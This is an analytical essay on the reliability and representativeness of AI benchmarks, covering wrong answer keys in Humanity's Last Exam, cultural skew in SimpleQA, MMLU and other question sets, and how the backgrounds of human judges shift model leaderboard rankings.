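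Removing searchable questions may have had a similar effect. A model with web search tends to give the answer in the literature, so a question was likely to be removed if its key agreed with the literature, but stayed if its key contradicted the literature, because the model appeared to fail. This would have increased the share of keys that contradict the literature, which is the share FutureHouse measured.

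The 2% chance of a match may be too low, since models and writers can share a misconception. If it were 30%, the share of wrong keys in the 85% case would be 20% instead of 26%. The filter removes shared mistakes, leaving those that models don't make. Benchmarks with model-written keys have the opposite problem, because a model gets credit for repeating its own mistakes.

The selection effect also implies that questions that got through only because of a wrong key should be easier than the others once corrected, since they did not have to be hard. The HLE-Verified scores are consistent with this. After the revisions, GPT-5.2 answered 52% of the revised items correctly, compared with about 40% of the unrevised ones (calculated from its overall score). For Grok 4.1, the figures are 43% and 24%. All seven models did better on the revised items, though Gemini 3 Pro by only about a point.

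This pattern has a second possible explanation. Zhai and colleagues had human experts make the final decisions, but models helped flag suspicious items and proposed some of the repairs, so the new keys may lean towards answers that models tend to give. To separate the two explanations, experts would have to correct a sample of items without seeing any model's answer.

MMLU, an older multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, gives some idea of the error rate without a filter. Students collected its questions from free online sources, and models did not have to fail a question for it to be included. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema et al., 2025) rechecked 5,700 of the questions by hand and estimated that 6.5% contained an error. The rate varied greatly between subjects and reached 57% in the virology sample. If 6.5% of HLE's submissions had contained wrong keys, the filter would have raised the rate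 to 19% with models that solve 70% of sound questions, and to 31% with models that solve 85%. HLE's questions are much harder to write correctly, so its initial rate could easily have been higher.

MMLU's errors are now mainly of historical interest, because models score close to the maximum on the test. In 2026, the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium published a *Nature* version of the HLE paper, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, which cites scores above 90% on MMLU as a reason for building HLE. At that level, faulty questions could account for most of a model's remaining wrong answers.

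### Where scores stand

HLE is approaching the same point. Artificial Analysis tests models on the 2,158 HLE questions without images, and in August 2026 the highest score was 55.5%, by Claude Fable 5. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools. The two figures aren't directly comparable, partly because tools such as web search can raise scores a lot.

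Wrong keys set a ceiling on these scores. If 15.4% of the keys are wrong, a model that always gave the true answer would score about 85%. Claude Fable 5.2 missed 25.8% of the questions, so up to 60% of its apparent mistakes could be on questions with a wrong key. If about a quarter of the questions have a fault that affects scoring, as the HLE-Verified results suggest, the ceiling is probably below 80%. A score well above the ceiling would be reason to suspect that the model had seen the answer keys during training or found them online.

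The HLE team has since released HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, half of them test reasoning and half test knowledge, and models answer without tools. Artificial Analysis now uses this set in its main index and lists the original HLE as a legacy test. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis measured a score of 68% for Claude Opus 5.5 on HLE-Diamond. High scores don't show that the set's answer keys are better, because the selected questions could be easier. An independent audit would be better evidence.

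### Error, ambiguity and answer convention

The audits group together faults that have different causes and remedies. One kind is the plain error, where the key is wrong on any reasonable reading of the question. One HLE item described a patient with complete paralysis of the oculomotor nerve, which controls most of the muscles that move the eye. The key placed the damage in the reticular formation, a network that runs through the brainstem. Zhai and colleagues changed the answer to the midbrain, where the nerve originates, a correction that doctors in any country should accept.

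An ambiguous question leaves out information that even an expert cannot supply from general knowledge. Yeadon and colleagues dropped three questions set in imaginary universes because the writers had not defined the alternative laws of physics precisely enough to determine a unique answer.

An unstated convention in an answer key is harder to spot, because the question looks complete to anyone who shares the convention. One HLE question uses Basquin's law, which relates the repeated stress on a metal part to the number of loading cycles before it breaks. Answering it requires choosing a maximum number of cycles. The key is based on 10 million, but Yeadon and colleagues point out that 1 million is an equally standard choice. A model that reasons correctly from 1 million gets no credit.

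The choice of convention can change the answer by about 20%, far too much for a grader to treat as rounding. Under Basquin's law, stress is proportional to the number of cycles raised to a small negative power. If that power is −0.1, the stress that a part can bear for 10 million cycles is 10^(−0.1), or 0.79, times what it can bear for 1 million. Adding "assume a limit of 10 million cycles" would repair the question, and the rewriting experiment by Majurski and Matuszek was also meant to state such assumptions. Such rewording cannot repair the item about the eye.

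Some cases fall between the categories. Speculative decoding speeds up a language model by having a smaller model draft text, which the larger one accepts or rejects word by word. An HLE question asked for the expected acceptance rate when the same model does both jobs. The original answer was less than 1, on the grounds that the two steps use different routines on the graphics chip, which produce slightly different numbers. Zhai and colleagues classed this as incorrect and changed the answer to exactly 1, which follows from the mathematics. But the question described a sanity check, and an engineer who ran one on real hardware might well see a rate just below 1. The two answers may differ because the writer approached the question as an engineer and the auditors approached it as theorists.

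Incorrect answers make up about 70% of the answer-key defects that Zhai and colleagues recorded in chemistry, and 97% in biology and medicine. Their scheme has no category for answers that follow a different but defensible convention, so they could have recorded such answers as incorrect. The figures therefore probably overstate the share of plain errors.

Comparing agreement within and between groups of specialists can distinguish conventions from ambiguities, just as it can distinguish different standards from a vague rubric. If the key were plainly wrong, specialists from any field who answered without seeing it would nearly all agree on a different answer.

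### The writer's field and the prize money

Faults that come from following a convention are the most likely to reflect a writer's background, because people learn conventions through training. But the fatigue question alone isn't enough to tell whether its writer followed the custom of a field, a particular textbook or a personal habit.

The incentives explain plain errors better. The prize and co-authorship went to writers whose questions models failed, and a wrong key made models fail as reliably as a difficult problem did. Even an honest writer who saw every model disagree with the key had a reason to recheck it, but the $5,000 prize was also a reason to conclude that the question was excellent. The five-minute limit then made reviewers less likely to find the mistake.

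The filter can also make error rates differ between fields whose writers are equally careful. Suppose that biologists and mathematicians both submit wrong keys 5% of the time, but models solve 85% of the biology questions with correct keys and only 70% of the mathematics questions with correct keys. After the filter, 26% of the remaining biology keys and 15% of the remaining mathematics keys are wrong. The higher rate of disagreement that HLE's makers found in biology, chemistry and health is therefore weak evidence about the people who wrote those questions.

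A question may be ambiguous because a specialist left out a condition that everyone in the field would assume. Ambiguity can also arise when a writer rewords a question until the models fail, since making it vaguer may work as well as making it harder.

Background and incentives can also reinforce each other. Suppose models would answer a type of question correctly 85% of the time if they used the writer's convention. If they always use it, the 15% they get wrong get past the filter. If they use it only half the time, they match the key on 42.5% of the questions, and 57.5% get through, almost four times as many. The filter therefore passes a larger share of questions from writers whose conventions differ from the models' usual ones. If models mostly follow the conventions common in English-language text, writers from small specialties or other academic traditions would contribute more than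 their share of the questions that get through, even if they made no more mistakes than anyone else.

None of the four audits tested this, because none compared error rates between contributors. An auditor who knew each writer's field, country and number of submissions could check whether the faults cluster by person, field or country, after adjusting for how well models did on each subject. If the faults don't cluster, the filter and the prize would be enough to explain them.

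## Audits of whose knowledge is tested

A benchmark can have correct answers to every question and still test a narrow range of knowledge. SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in 2024, contains 4,326 short factual questions. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), which introduced the benchmark, lists topic diversity as one of its strengths. But Zahra, Islam Sk. and Chung (2026) audited the whole set in *Whose Facts Count?* and found that 117 questions, about one in 37, ask for the founding date of a Colombian municipality.

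Zahra and colleagues found that 362 SimpleQA questions (8.4%) concern the Global South, roughly the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Of these, 128 are about Colombia, and without them the share falls to 5.4%. The questions about Colombian founding dates make SimpleQA look more international, although they test one kind of record from one country.

### Who wrote the Colombian questions

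Zahra and colleagues attribute the founding-date questions to one contributor. They mention an annotator analysis but don't describe its method, and elsewhere they credit the finding to an earlier audit by Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*. Haas and colleagues counted 119 such questions and inferred from their similarity that they probably came from the same person. This is plausible, but outsiders can't confirm it because OpenAI did not release contributor IDs.

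Even if one person wrote them all, we don't know where that person was from. A Colombian may have chosen a familiar subject, or someone elsewhere may have found a list of towns with dates. The sources for SimpleQA include 72 links to Spanish Wikipedia articles on Colombian municipalities, so someone involved could probably read Spanish. But at least two people supplied links for each question, so the person who read Spanish may not have written the question.

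Haas and colleagues think badly designed incentives were the likely cause. SimpleQA's makers wanted questions that had a single, stable answer and that models often got wrong. A question about the founding date of a small town meets both requirements, and a writer can reuse its wording for many other towns. The dataset also has smaller clusters, such as eight questions on the codes of regional transport offices in India and seven on episodes of *South Park*. These look more like the result of writers reusing a template that worked than an effect of their nationality.

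The Colombian cluster has a limited effect on scores. If one model answered 30 percentage points more of the founding-date questions correctly than another, it would gain 0.8 points on the whole benchmark. Haas and colleagues removed 38% of SimpleQA's questions because they shared a source or closely resembled others, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell only from 55.1% to 54.4%. This change is hard to interpret because the researchers preferred to keep questions that three other models had missed.

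Zahra and colleagues also scored every question on six possible cultural shortcomings, such as depending on English-language written sources. SimpleQA averaged 1.78 points, compared with 0.64 for 50 questions they wrote to represent other traditions of knowledge. However, 1.00 of the 1.14-point difference comes from the item on English-language sources, where every SimpleQA question scored 1 and all of their own scored 0. They also gave a 1 on that item to all 600 chatbot prompts in a second dataset, although about a quarter of those weren't in English. For two of the other shortcomings, the raters agreed less than expected by chance. The topic counts are therefore much better evidence than the scores.

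### American knowledge in a translated exam

Developers often translate MMLU, an English-language test of 57 subjects, to evaluate models in other languages. In *Global MMLU*, Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024) examined how much of the test depends on local knowledge. They drew 50 questions at random from each subject, 2,850 in all. At least three annotators read each question and marked whether answering it required knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect of English, and if so, which culture or region. A question counted as culturally sensitive if at least half of its annotators applied the same tag.

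The audit found 792 culturally sensitive questions, 28% of the sample. Among questions with a single cultural tag, 86.5% required knowledge of Western culture, compared with 4% for South Asian culture and 1.1% for African culture. Of the Western questions, 73.9% required knowledge of the United States and 8% required knowledge of the United Kingdom. Of the regional tags, 64.5% were for North America and 20.4% were for Europe.

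These percentages apply to subsets, so they sound more dramatic than the shares of the whole sample. They imply that about 8% of the sample required knowledge of American culture and about 12% required regional knowledge of North America, with some overlap. This is still a lot for a test that developers use to measure a model's knowledge in Swahili or Korean.

A tagged question can still be fair. Annotators tagged all 50 questions from the Moral Scenarios subject, whose instructions ask about moral standards in the US. Naming the country avoids the ambiguity of the drinking-age question, but answering still requires knowledge of the US.

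Singh, Romanou and colleagues then ranked 14 models in each language on the full sample, on the culturally sensitive questions and on the rest. Compared with the full ranking, models moved a total of 7.3 places per language on the sensitive questions and 3.7 places on the others. They concluded that cultural content distorts rankings, but the sizes of the two groups would produce a similar pattern anyway. A model's full score is a weighted average:

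full score = 0.28 × score on sensitive questions + 0.72 × score on other questions

A model's score on the 792 sensitive questions must therefore be 2.6 times as far from its overall score as its score on the other 2,058 questions. The same is true of the gap between any two models. If the questions were split at random into groups of these sizes, scores on the smaller group would also be further from the overall score.

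The groups also cover different subjects. Humanities make up 56% of the sensitive questions and 10% of the others, so a model that is good at history but weak at chemistry would rank higher on the sensitive questions regardless of its cultural knowledge. Singh, Romanou and colleagues also made a smaller version with 200 questions of each kind per language. They report that rankings still changed more on the sensitive questions, particularly in languages with little training data. This is better evidence, but a score based on 200 questions has a standard error of more than three points, and most models that changed rank moved only one place.

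### Who makes question-answering benchmarks

Kraft, Simon and Schimmler (2025), in *Social Bias in Popular Question-Answering Benchmarks*, looked for information about the people who made the benchmarks. They read the papers behind 30 benchmarks, choosing the 20 most cited that were still in use and ten others that often appeared in developers' reports on new models. Two people coded each paper, with good agreement (kappa .78).

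People wrote the items for 20 of the 30 benchmarks, and 29 involved human annotation of some kind. Of those 29 papers, 17 gave no demographic information about the annotators, and none reported their age, gender or ethnicity. The four that gave a country or region listed the United States, Canada or North America. Kraft and colleagues learned more from the authors' affiliations. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle co-authored 13 of the papers, and researchers at the University of Washington, in the same city, co-authored eight. All but one of the benchmarks were in English only.

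Kraft and colleagues then identified the people, places and events mentioned in 20 of the datasets and looked them up in Wikidata, a public database of facts. Most of the places were in North America and Western Europe. In BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, 56% of the location names were in the United States and 9% in the United Kingdom. In StrategyQA, whose questions require several steps of reasoning, the figures were 31% and 15%. Christianity or Catholicism was one of the three most common religions in 14 of the 15 datasets with enough religious information to analyse.

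Some of their findings are less reliable because a program had to match names to database entries. For example, they report that the men in GSM8K, the benchmark of school word problems, were often athletes, while the women were more often entertainers. But these problems are mostly about invented characters with ordinary first names, and the program may have matched many of them to celebrities. A word count avoids this problem. In CommonsenseQA, "he", "man" or "his" appeared in 179 questions and "she", "woman", "her" or "hers" in 49.

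A skewed mix of topics can hide a model's weaknesses. If 90% of the questions are about places that a model answers accurately on, it can score over 90% while getting most of the other questions wrong. Branford and Kraft cite experiments by Uzunoglu, Li and Khashabi (2025) in which averaging over unevenly represented topics hid such weaknesses.

### What local writers change

Local writers can remove questions that make little sense in their country and add ones that outsiders would not think of. *KoBBQ* (2023) adapted an American benchmark of social bias for Korea. It kept some items, changed the stereotyped group in others, and removed those that did not fit. It also added four categories of prejudice found in Korea, which a translation would have left out. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026), a study of Icelandic benchmarks, questions whether American grade-school science questions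 are a sensible test for Icelandic, however good the translation.

*MultiLoKo* (Hupkes and Bogoychev, 2025) compares local questions with translated ones. The researchers took popular Wikipedia pages in each of 31 languages, including English, and had annotators reject topics too widely known elsewhere. Native speakers then wrote 500 questions per language. Professionals translated the English questions into the other 30 languages, so each of those languages had one set about local topics and another about topics relevant to English speakers.

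The choice of set greatly affected scores in individual languages. GPT-4o scored 22 points lower on one set than on the other in one language, and 14 points higher in another. The order of the languages from easiest to hardest also changed, which matters to a developer deciding which language to improve first. But when scores were averaged over all languages, the 11 models ranked in the same order on both sets.

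This stability may be partly due to the choice of models, whose average scores on local questions ranged from 2.5% to 34.4%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet led Llama 3.1 70B Chat by 5.2 points on local questions but, judging by the reported averages, by only 1.1 points on translated ones. A change of this size could reverse the order of two closely matched models. Averaging over 31 languages also hides any reversal within a single language.

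The results of *MSQA* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which tested 21 newer models, show signs of such reversals. Native speakers wrote 1,064 questions about their own cultures in 11 languages, using local sources. An audit found direct English-language evidence for only 43 of the 913 non-English questions, whereas about 99% of SimpleQA's source links lead to English pages. The scores in the table combine a model's accuracy on all questions with its accuracy on those it tried to answer.

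| Model | English | Chinese | French | Korean | Thai | All 11 languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 58.8 | 44.5 | 66.5 | 62.4 | 58.5 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60.5 | 50.9 | 55.1 | 45.8 | 49.5 | 50.8 |
| Doubao-2.0-Pro-H | 53.3 | 55.7 | 48.0 | 34.0 | 30.9 | 44.3 |

Doubao, a Chinese model, beat GPT-5.5 by 11 points on the Chinese questions and trailed it by 11 overall. Six Chinese models outscored GPT-5.5 on the Chinese questions, but only DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so on the English ones. Each of these two languages had 150 questions, so chance could partly explain any single comparison, but the pattern across models is harder to attribute to chance. This kind of interaction between model and question writer can reverse a ranking, although the language and topics changed along with the writers.

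Other results from MSQA are harder to interpret. Chen and colleagues emphasise that models rank differently on MSQA than on SimpleQA. For example, one version of Qwen 3.5 came second among the compared models on SimpleQA but eighth on MSQA. But writers could try their questions on commercial models first, and reviewers rechecked questions that GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 or Doubao usually got right. This may have put later models from those three families at a disadvantage. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which came first on MSQA, also graded all the answers.

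Chen and colleagues also describe Claude Opus 4.7 as collapsing on Chinese, where it scored 11.3, compared with 43.9 for its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6. Opus 4.7 declined to answer 39% of all MSQA questions, up from 18% for Opus 4.6, so its lower score may reflect more refusals rather than less knowledge about China.

Locally written tests may also match users' preferences better than translated ones. According to *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* (2025), scores on CMMLU, an exam benchmark made in China, correlated at 0.68 with human preferences in Chinese, compared with 0.47 and 0.49 for two translations of MMLU. But *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) objects that this analysis did not control for the models' general strength, which could account for part of the difference.

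### Local writers also choose a narrow slice

Replacing an American writer with a Thai one does not guarantee a representative picture of Thailand. The Thai writer might choose temples and festivals because they seem typical of the country, or might know little about how people live in another region or social class.

*CulturalBench* (Chiu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) collected 1,696 questions about 45 countries and regions from writers who chose their own topics, and their choices varied by country. Food accounted for 14 of the roughly 36 questions from Italy (38.9%), while writers from Israel wrote more about religion (23.8%). These may be topics that Italians and Israelis care about, or ones they expect foreigners to find interesting.

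Some of the answers were also close to stereotypes. Chiu and colleagues tried a method that ignored the question and picked whichever of the four options was most closely associated with the country's name, such as chopsticks for China. It was right 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The checking procedure may have contributed to this. Chiu and colleagues had five local people answer each question and kept it only if at least four agreed. This rule removes mistakes, but it also removes customs that differ between regions, religions or generations.

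*Hire Your Anthropologist!* (2025) criticizes several cultural benchmarks, including BLEnD, which covers everyday life in 16 countries, for treating a few annotators' answers as those of a whole group. It argues that this hides differences of class, gender, generation and religion. Recruiting in more countries solves only part of the problem. More than 350 people in over 65 countries contributed to *Global PIQA* (2025), a benchmark of practical common sense, but they ranged only from undergraduate researchers to professors. A farmer and a professor from the same country might write different questions about everyday life.

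Rules meant to make questions local can also narrow the topics they cover. Hupkes and Bogoychev excluded topics that are famous worldwide, and Chen and colleagues required every question to be closely tied to one culture. People in Sweden also ask about YouTube, physics and American films, so a benchmark of only Swedish topics could measure knowledge of Sweden well but be a poor guide to how useful a model is to Swedes.

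Differences between writers can also look like differences in what models know. Tagalog, a language of the Philippines, had the second-highest average score of MultiLoKo's 31 languages. Hupkes and Bogoychev suspect that the Tagalog writers asked easier questions. Statistical tests that compare an item's difficulty across translations can help investigate such cases.

These are good reasons to manage local writers carefully, but not to go back to translation. Chiu and colleagues capped the number of questions per writer at between three and seven, depending on how many writers were available. With a cap of seven, SimpleQA would have needed at least 17 contributors to write 117 questions about Colombian founding dates. Clear instructions can also help. *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (2026) found that most earlier projects on cultural knowledge had published no guidelines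 for their annotators. It proposes guidelines for writers who grew up and still live in the culture, and a review that can reject their suggestions.

### Why skewed content doesn't reveal its cause

A benchmark whose questions are mostly about the United States underrepresents knowledge of other places, whoever wrote them. This skew alone doesn't show that the writers' background caused it. Kraft and colleagues acknowledge that they could not test whether it did, because the benchmark papers disclosed too little about the people who made the benchmarks.

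In many benchmarks, the choice of source material limited the content before the writers or annotators began. BoolQ's questions came from Google searches, so its American skew reflects whose searches the makers collected and which ones they kept. DROP, a reading benchmark, draws on summaries of American football games and on history articles, which helps explain why most of the people in it are men. Nigerian writers given the same game summaries would also have written about American football.

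The content of INCLUDE, a benchmark of local exam questions in 44 languages, depends on what each country's examiners consider worth testing and which exams its makers could obtain. *GIMMICK Globally Inclusive Multimodal Multitask Cultural Knowledge Benchmarking* (Schneider, Holtermann and colleagues, 2025) draws on UNESCO's list of intangible cultural heritage. GPT-4o drafted questions about images of the listed traditions, and 18 annotators from varied backgrounds checked them. The annotators could reject bad questions but couldn't add traditions missing from the list.

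Rules for verifying answers narrow the choice further. In one part of *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), Wikipedia must explicitly support every answer. This rule is sensible given the aim of testing facts that models had probably seen in training, but it excludes local knowledge that nobody has added to Wikipedia, even if the question writer knows it well.

The pronouns in CommonsenseQA are better evidence that the writers influenced the benchmark. One question uses "he" for a person working on a sculpture, though nothing in the task required it. But this doesn't show that male writers were responsible, because women may also have used "he" by default.

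MultiLoKo and MSQA don't establish whether writers' backgrounds affect their questions either, because both required local content. MultiLoKo's writers worked from passages already screened for local relevance, and MSQA's had to look for facts specific to their culture. An outsider who read the same language and worked from the same pages might have written similar questions. CulturalBench gave its writers more freedom, so its differences in topic are better evidence that background matters. But it has only a few dozen questions for some countries, such as Italy, and each writer could contribute several of them.

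Researchers could separate the effect of the source from that of the writer by asking writers from several countries to write half their questions about randomly assigned articles and half about topics they choose. If the groups' questions differed only on the chosen topics, the writers' background would mainly affect which topics they chose. If the questions also differed on the assigned articles, background would affect what the writers noticed in a text or how they asked about it.

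## Comparisons of model rankings across groups of judges

Many benchmarks of open-ended conversation have no answer key. People choose the better of two models' answers, and a leaderboard ranks the models by how often they win. Since groups of annotators label the same comments differently, groups of judges might also prefer different models.

HUMAINE is a leaderboard designed to test whether model rankings depend on who the judges are. In 2025 and 2026, public leaderboards mostly relied on anonymous volunteers, but Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, recruited 23,404 people of known background in the United States and Britain to judge 28 models. All three work at Prolific, which recruits paid participants for studies, so they have a commercial interest in showing that the choice of judges matters. They released their data, so outsiders can check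 the results.

The participants came from 22 overlapping groups, or strata. The US and the UK each had three age bands and four ethnic groups, and political affiliation added three groups in the US and five in the UK. Participants chose their own topic and sent each message to two anonymous models at once. After at least three rounds, they picked an overall winner or declared a tie. They also compared the models on four narrower qualities, including communication style and "trust, ethics and safety".

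### From votes to a weighted ranking

Each stratum supplied between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons. But 28 models form 378 pairs, so a stratum has only five to seven comparisons per pair on average. To get usable estimates from so few, Petrova and colleagues analysed all the votes together with a hierarchical Bradley-Terry-Davidson model. The Bradley-Terry part gives every AI model a skill score and predicts votes from the difference between two scores, much as chess ratings do. Davidson's extension allows for ties. The hierarchical part allows groups of judges to differ:

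1. Each AI model has a baseline skill and an adjustment for every age, ethnic and political group. The adjustment is positive if that group likes the model more than other groups do.
2. For each judge, the calculation adds the three adjustments that apply, divides the sum by √3 and adds the result to the baseline skill.
3. The first model's total minus the second's is its advantage, η, which determines the chances of a win and a tie.
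4. The data also determine how large the adjustments for each trait can be. If age groups hardly differ, all the age adjustments shrink towards zero, so a few odd votes can't create a large difference.

With ν for how readily judges declare a tie, the chances are

first model wins = e^η / (e^η + e^(−η) + ν)

tie = ν / (e^η + e^(−η) + ν).

Suppose model P's baseline skill is 0.2 higher than model Q's. The age adjustments favour P by 0.5 among the youngest judges and Q by 0.5 among the oldest, and the other traits make no difference. If ν is 0.22, the predictions are as follows.

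| Judges' age | P's advantage | P wins | Tie | Q wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 0.49 | 66% | 9% | 25% |
| 35–54 | 0.20 | 54% | 10% | 36% |
| 55 and over | −0.09 | 41% | 10% | 49% |

The last step, post-stratification, weights each group by its share of the population in the census. If 30% of adults were in each of the two younger bands and 40% in the oldest, the average age adjustment would be −0.05. Dividing by √3 gives −0.03, so P's advantage in the whole population would be 0.17. P would rank first even though the oldest group prefers Q.

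### How far the rankings moved

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models. It also ranked first among the oldest judges in both the United States and Britain. Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain, it ranked second among the youngest judges and tenth among the oldest.

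On average, a model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Chance probably explains little of the gap between age and the other traits, because the groups were similar in size and chance should have moved the ranks about as much for ethnicity as for age. The shrinkage in step 4 exaggerates the gap somewhat, because it reduces weak effects the most.

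The difference between politics and ethnicity is too small to rely on. Prolific's *HUMAINE*, a post about an earlier release with 27 models, reports the opposite order, with moderate disagreement between ethnic groups and little between political ones. It also says that group differences were too small to fundamentally change the top of the ranking. This fairly describes first place but not the places below it. Magistral Medium, Grok 4 and Grok 3 had overlapping margins of error, and a modest change in skill can move a model several places when models are this close.

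On trust, ethics and safety, judges declared a tie 65% of the time, compared with 10% when choosing the overall winner. The models may have been equally trustworthy, or the issue may never have come up, since most participants were looking for information on subjects such as health, sport and cooking. Only about a third of the judgements therefore help to rank the models on trustworthiness. A benchmark of trustworthiness would need conversations that test it.

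### What people ask and how they judge

Participants in HUMAINE chose their own topics, so a difference in rankings between groups reflects both what people ask and how they judge the answers. For example, if older people ask more about health and Magistral Medium gives poor health advice, the model will rank lower among older people even if young and old would judge every answer the same way.

A model's ranking can change considerably with the topic of the prompts. In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) analysed 135,634 votes from Arena, a public website where anyone can type a prompt and vote on two anonymous answers. None of the eight Claude models ranked in the top 20 overall, but three ranked in the top five on prompts about processing and analysing data. Different people may have voted on those prompts, so the difference may not be due to topic alone.

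The older PRISM project provides some evidence on both questions. In late 2023, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues collected 8,011 conversations between 1,500 people and 21 models, all now obsolete, for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024). They asked participants to discuss their values in some conversations, something controversial in others, and anything they liked in the rest. Participants rated up to four models' answers to their opening prompt on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

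The rankings changed with the kind of conversation. Zephyr 7B did well on controversial subjects but not in the unguided conversations, and Claude 2 did the reverse. Rankings also changed with the participants' region. One Llama model ranked seven places lower in Asia than overall, and one Mistral model ranked seven places higher in Africa. But when Kirk and colleagues drew 100 participants at random, noise blurred the differences between the top ten models, so some of the regional shifts could also be noise.

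The researchers acknowledge that differences in topic confound their comparisons, and looked for cases where different people asked the same question. Seven religious and seven non-religious participants, for example, asked whether God exists. Ratings still differed when the question was the same. This suggests that judgement varies between individuals, but 14 people are too few to attribute the difference to religion.

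Scale AI, which runs the SEAL Showdown leaderboard, has tried to statistically separate the effect of voters' professions from the effect of prompt topics. In *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage*, Gu, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested whether a voter's profession helped predict 108,176 votes. If profession made no difference, their test statistic would average about 209. It was 393, and fell to 305 when they controlled for the prompt's topic, so broad topics account for about half of the apparent effect of profession.

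The other half is weaker evidence of different tastes than it seems. Even among questions about technology, software and data specialists asked more about managing servers, while other people asked more about building AI models. The test also appears to treat each vote as independent, although many people voted several times. A design effect of about 1.5 would be enough to produce a statistic of 305 by chance.

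An experiment could separate the effect of who writes the prompts from the effect of who judges the answers. Researchers would collect prompts from younger and older people, record each model's answers once, and have both age groups judge the answers to both sets of prompts. The table shows invented results for the share of votes that model P wins against model Q.

| | Younger judges | Older judges |
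|---|---|---|
| Younger people's prompts | 62% | 56% |
| Older people's prompts | 50% | 44% |

A study like HUMAINE would yield only the 62% and the 44%, an 18-point gap between the age groups. The crossed design shows that 12 of those points come from the prompts and 6 from the judges.

Judging a stranger's conversation is different from judging one's own, because the person who asked knows what they needed. The experiment should therefore include some judges who are strangers from the asker's own age group. If they disagree with the asker as much as older strangers do, age is not the cause of the disagreement. Researchers would need about 1,100 votes from each age group on a single pair of models to have an 80% chance of detecting a 6-point difference between judges, so they could test only a few models.

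### Who votes on public arenas

Arena's voters are self-selected, and little is known about them. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) is the newest study of them, but its votes date from May 2023 to August 2024. The data identify voters only by a code derived from their network address, so one person can appear as several voters, and several people sharing a connection can appear as one. The most active 1% of these codes accounted for 22% of the 1.26 million votes studied, or about 70 votes each.

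The prompts also suggest an unusual population. Jung and colleagues found that about 30% were about software and AI. More than 1,000 were simple greetings, and voters still picked a winner in 79% of those. HUMAINE's participants asked for technical help in only 2.4% of conversations. The two leaderboards differ in both judges and questions, so comparing their rankings can't show whether the judges or the questions matter more.

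Arena's voters also became stricter. Chen, Zheng and Zhu found that the share of votes for "both are bad" rose from 15.5% to 23.3% in 14 pairs of models whose versions never changed. But across all such pairs in 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend, so the voters' growing strictness hardly affected which model they preferred.

Arena's public data include the language of each prompt but not the voter's age, country or profession. Arena's occupational leaderboards sort prompts by the profession they relate to, so a vote on a legal question may not come from a lawyer. Studies of group differences on Arena have therefore used the prompt's language to distinguish groups.

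*Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka et al., 2026) ranked 52 models separately for each language family. The top five models overall moved by 5 to 14 places on average, and Grok 4 came last among voters who wrote in Afro-Asiatic languages, which include Arabic and Hebrew. Language groups differed more than random groups of votes did, so the effect is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Part of the analysis included groups with as few as 50 votes, in which each model would appear about twice.

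They also report that 72% of decisive votes cancel out, because another voter chose the opposite winner for the same pair. This would happen even if everyone had the same tastes, if random lapses gave the weaker model in each pair 36% of the votes. Each of those votes would cancel one vote for the stronger model, for a total of 72%.

*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often two language groups preferred different models. For the five most disputed pairs, the rate was 42% to 47%. Two equally good models would reach about 50% by chance, so these rates alone are weak evidence that the groups' preferences differ. The comparison between Claude Opus 4 with extended thinking and Gemini 2.0 Flash is more informative. Claude was stronger overall, but voters who wrote in languages other than English liked Gemini much more than the overall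 ranking suggests. However, Gemini may have written better Polish or Chinese, which could explain the result even if the voters' tastes were the same.

### Weighting votes to match a population

A leaderboard that records its voters' backgrounds can correct for some of the imbalance. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) gives the backgrounds of the leaderboard's users, who can decline to vote. Of these users, 58.2% were aged 18 to 34, only 7.4% were 55 or over, and 88.6% had a degree. If voters with this mix of ages judged P and Q from the earlier example, P's advantage would be 0.35, about twice the 0.17 in the weighted population. Weighting the votes by age would bring it back to 0.17.

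Weighting the votes makes the results less precise. If people aged 55 and over are 40% of the population but 7.4% of the voters, each of their votes has to count 5.4 times. With the same population shares as before, 10,000 weighted votes would give results about as precise as 3,900 votes from a representative sample. Recruiting more older people, as HUMAINE did, avoids most of this loss of precision.

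Weights can't correct for traits that nobody recorded. HUMAINE's weights exclude gender and education, and they can't correct for its reliance on people who take paid online studies. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), which uses quotas to make panels of raters resemble the public, calls such quotas "imperfect proxies for values".

HUMAINE's weighting also assumes that the effects of age, ethnicity and politics simply add up. Petrova and colleagues checked this using tie rates. In the US, the effects of age and politics were almost additive, but in the UK, about half of the variation in tie rates between combinations of politics and ethnicity did not fit the assumption. Some of those combinations had very few votes, and Black supporters of Reform UK cast only 26. The check is also indirect, because a tie rate doesn't show which model a group prefers.

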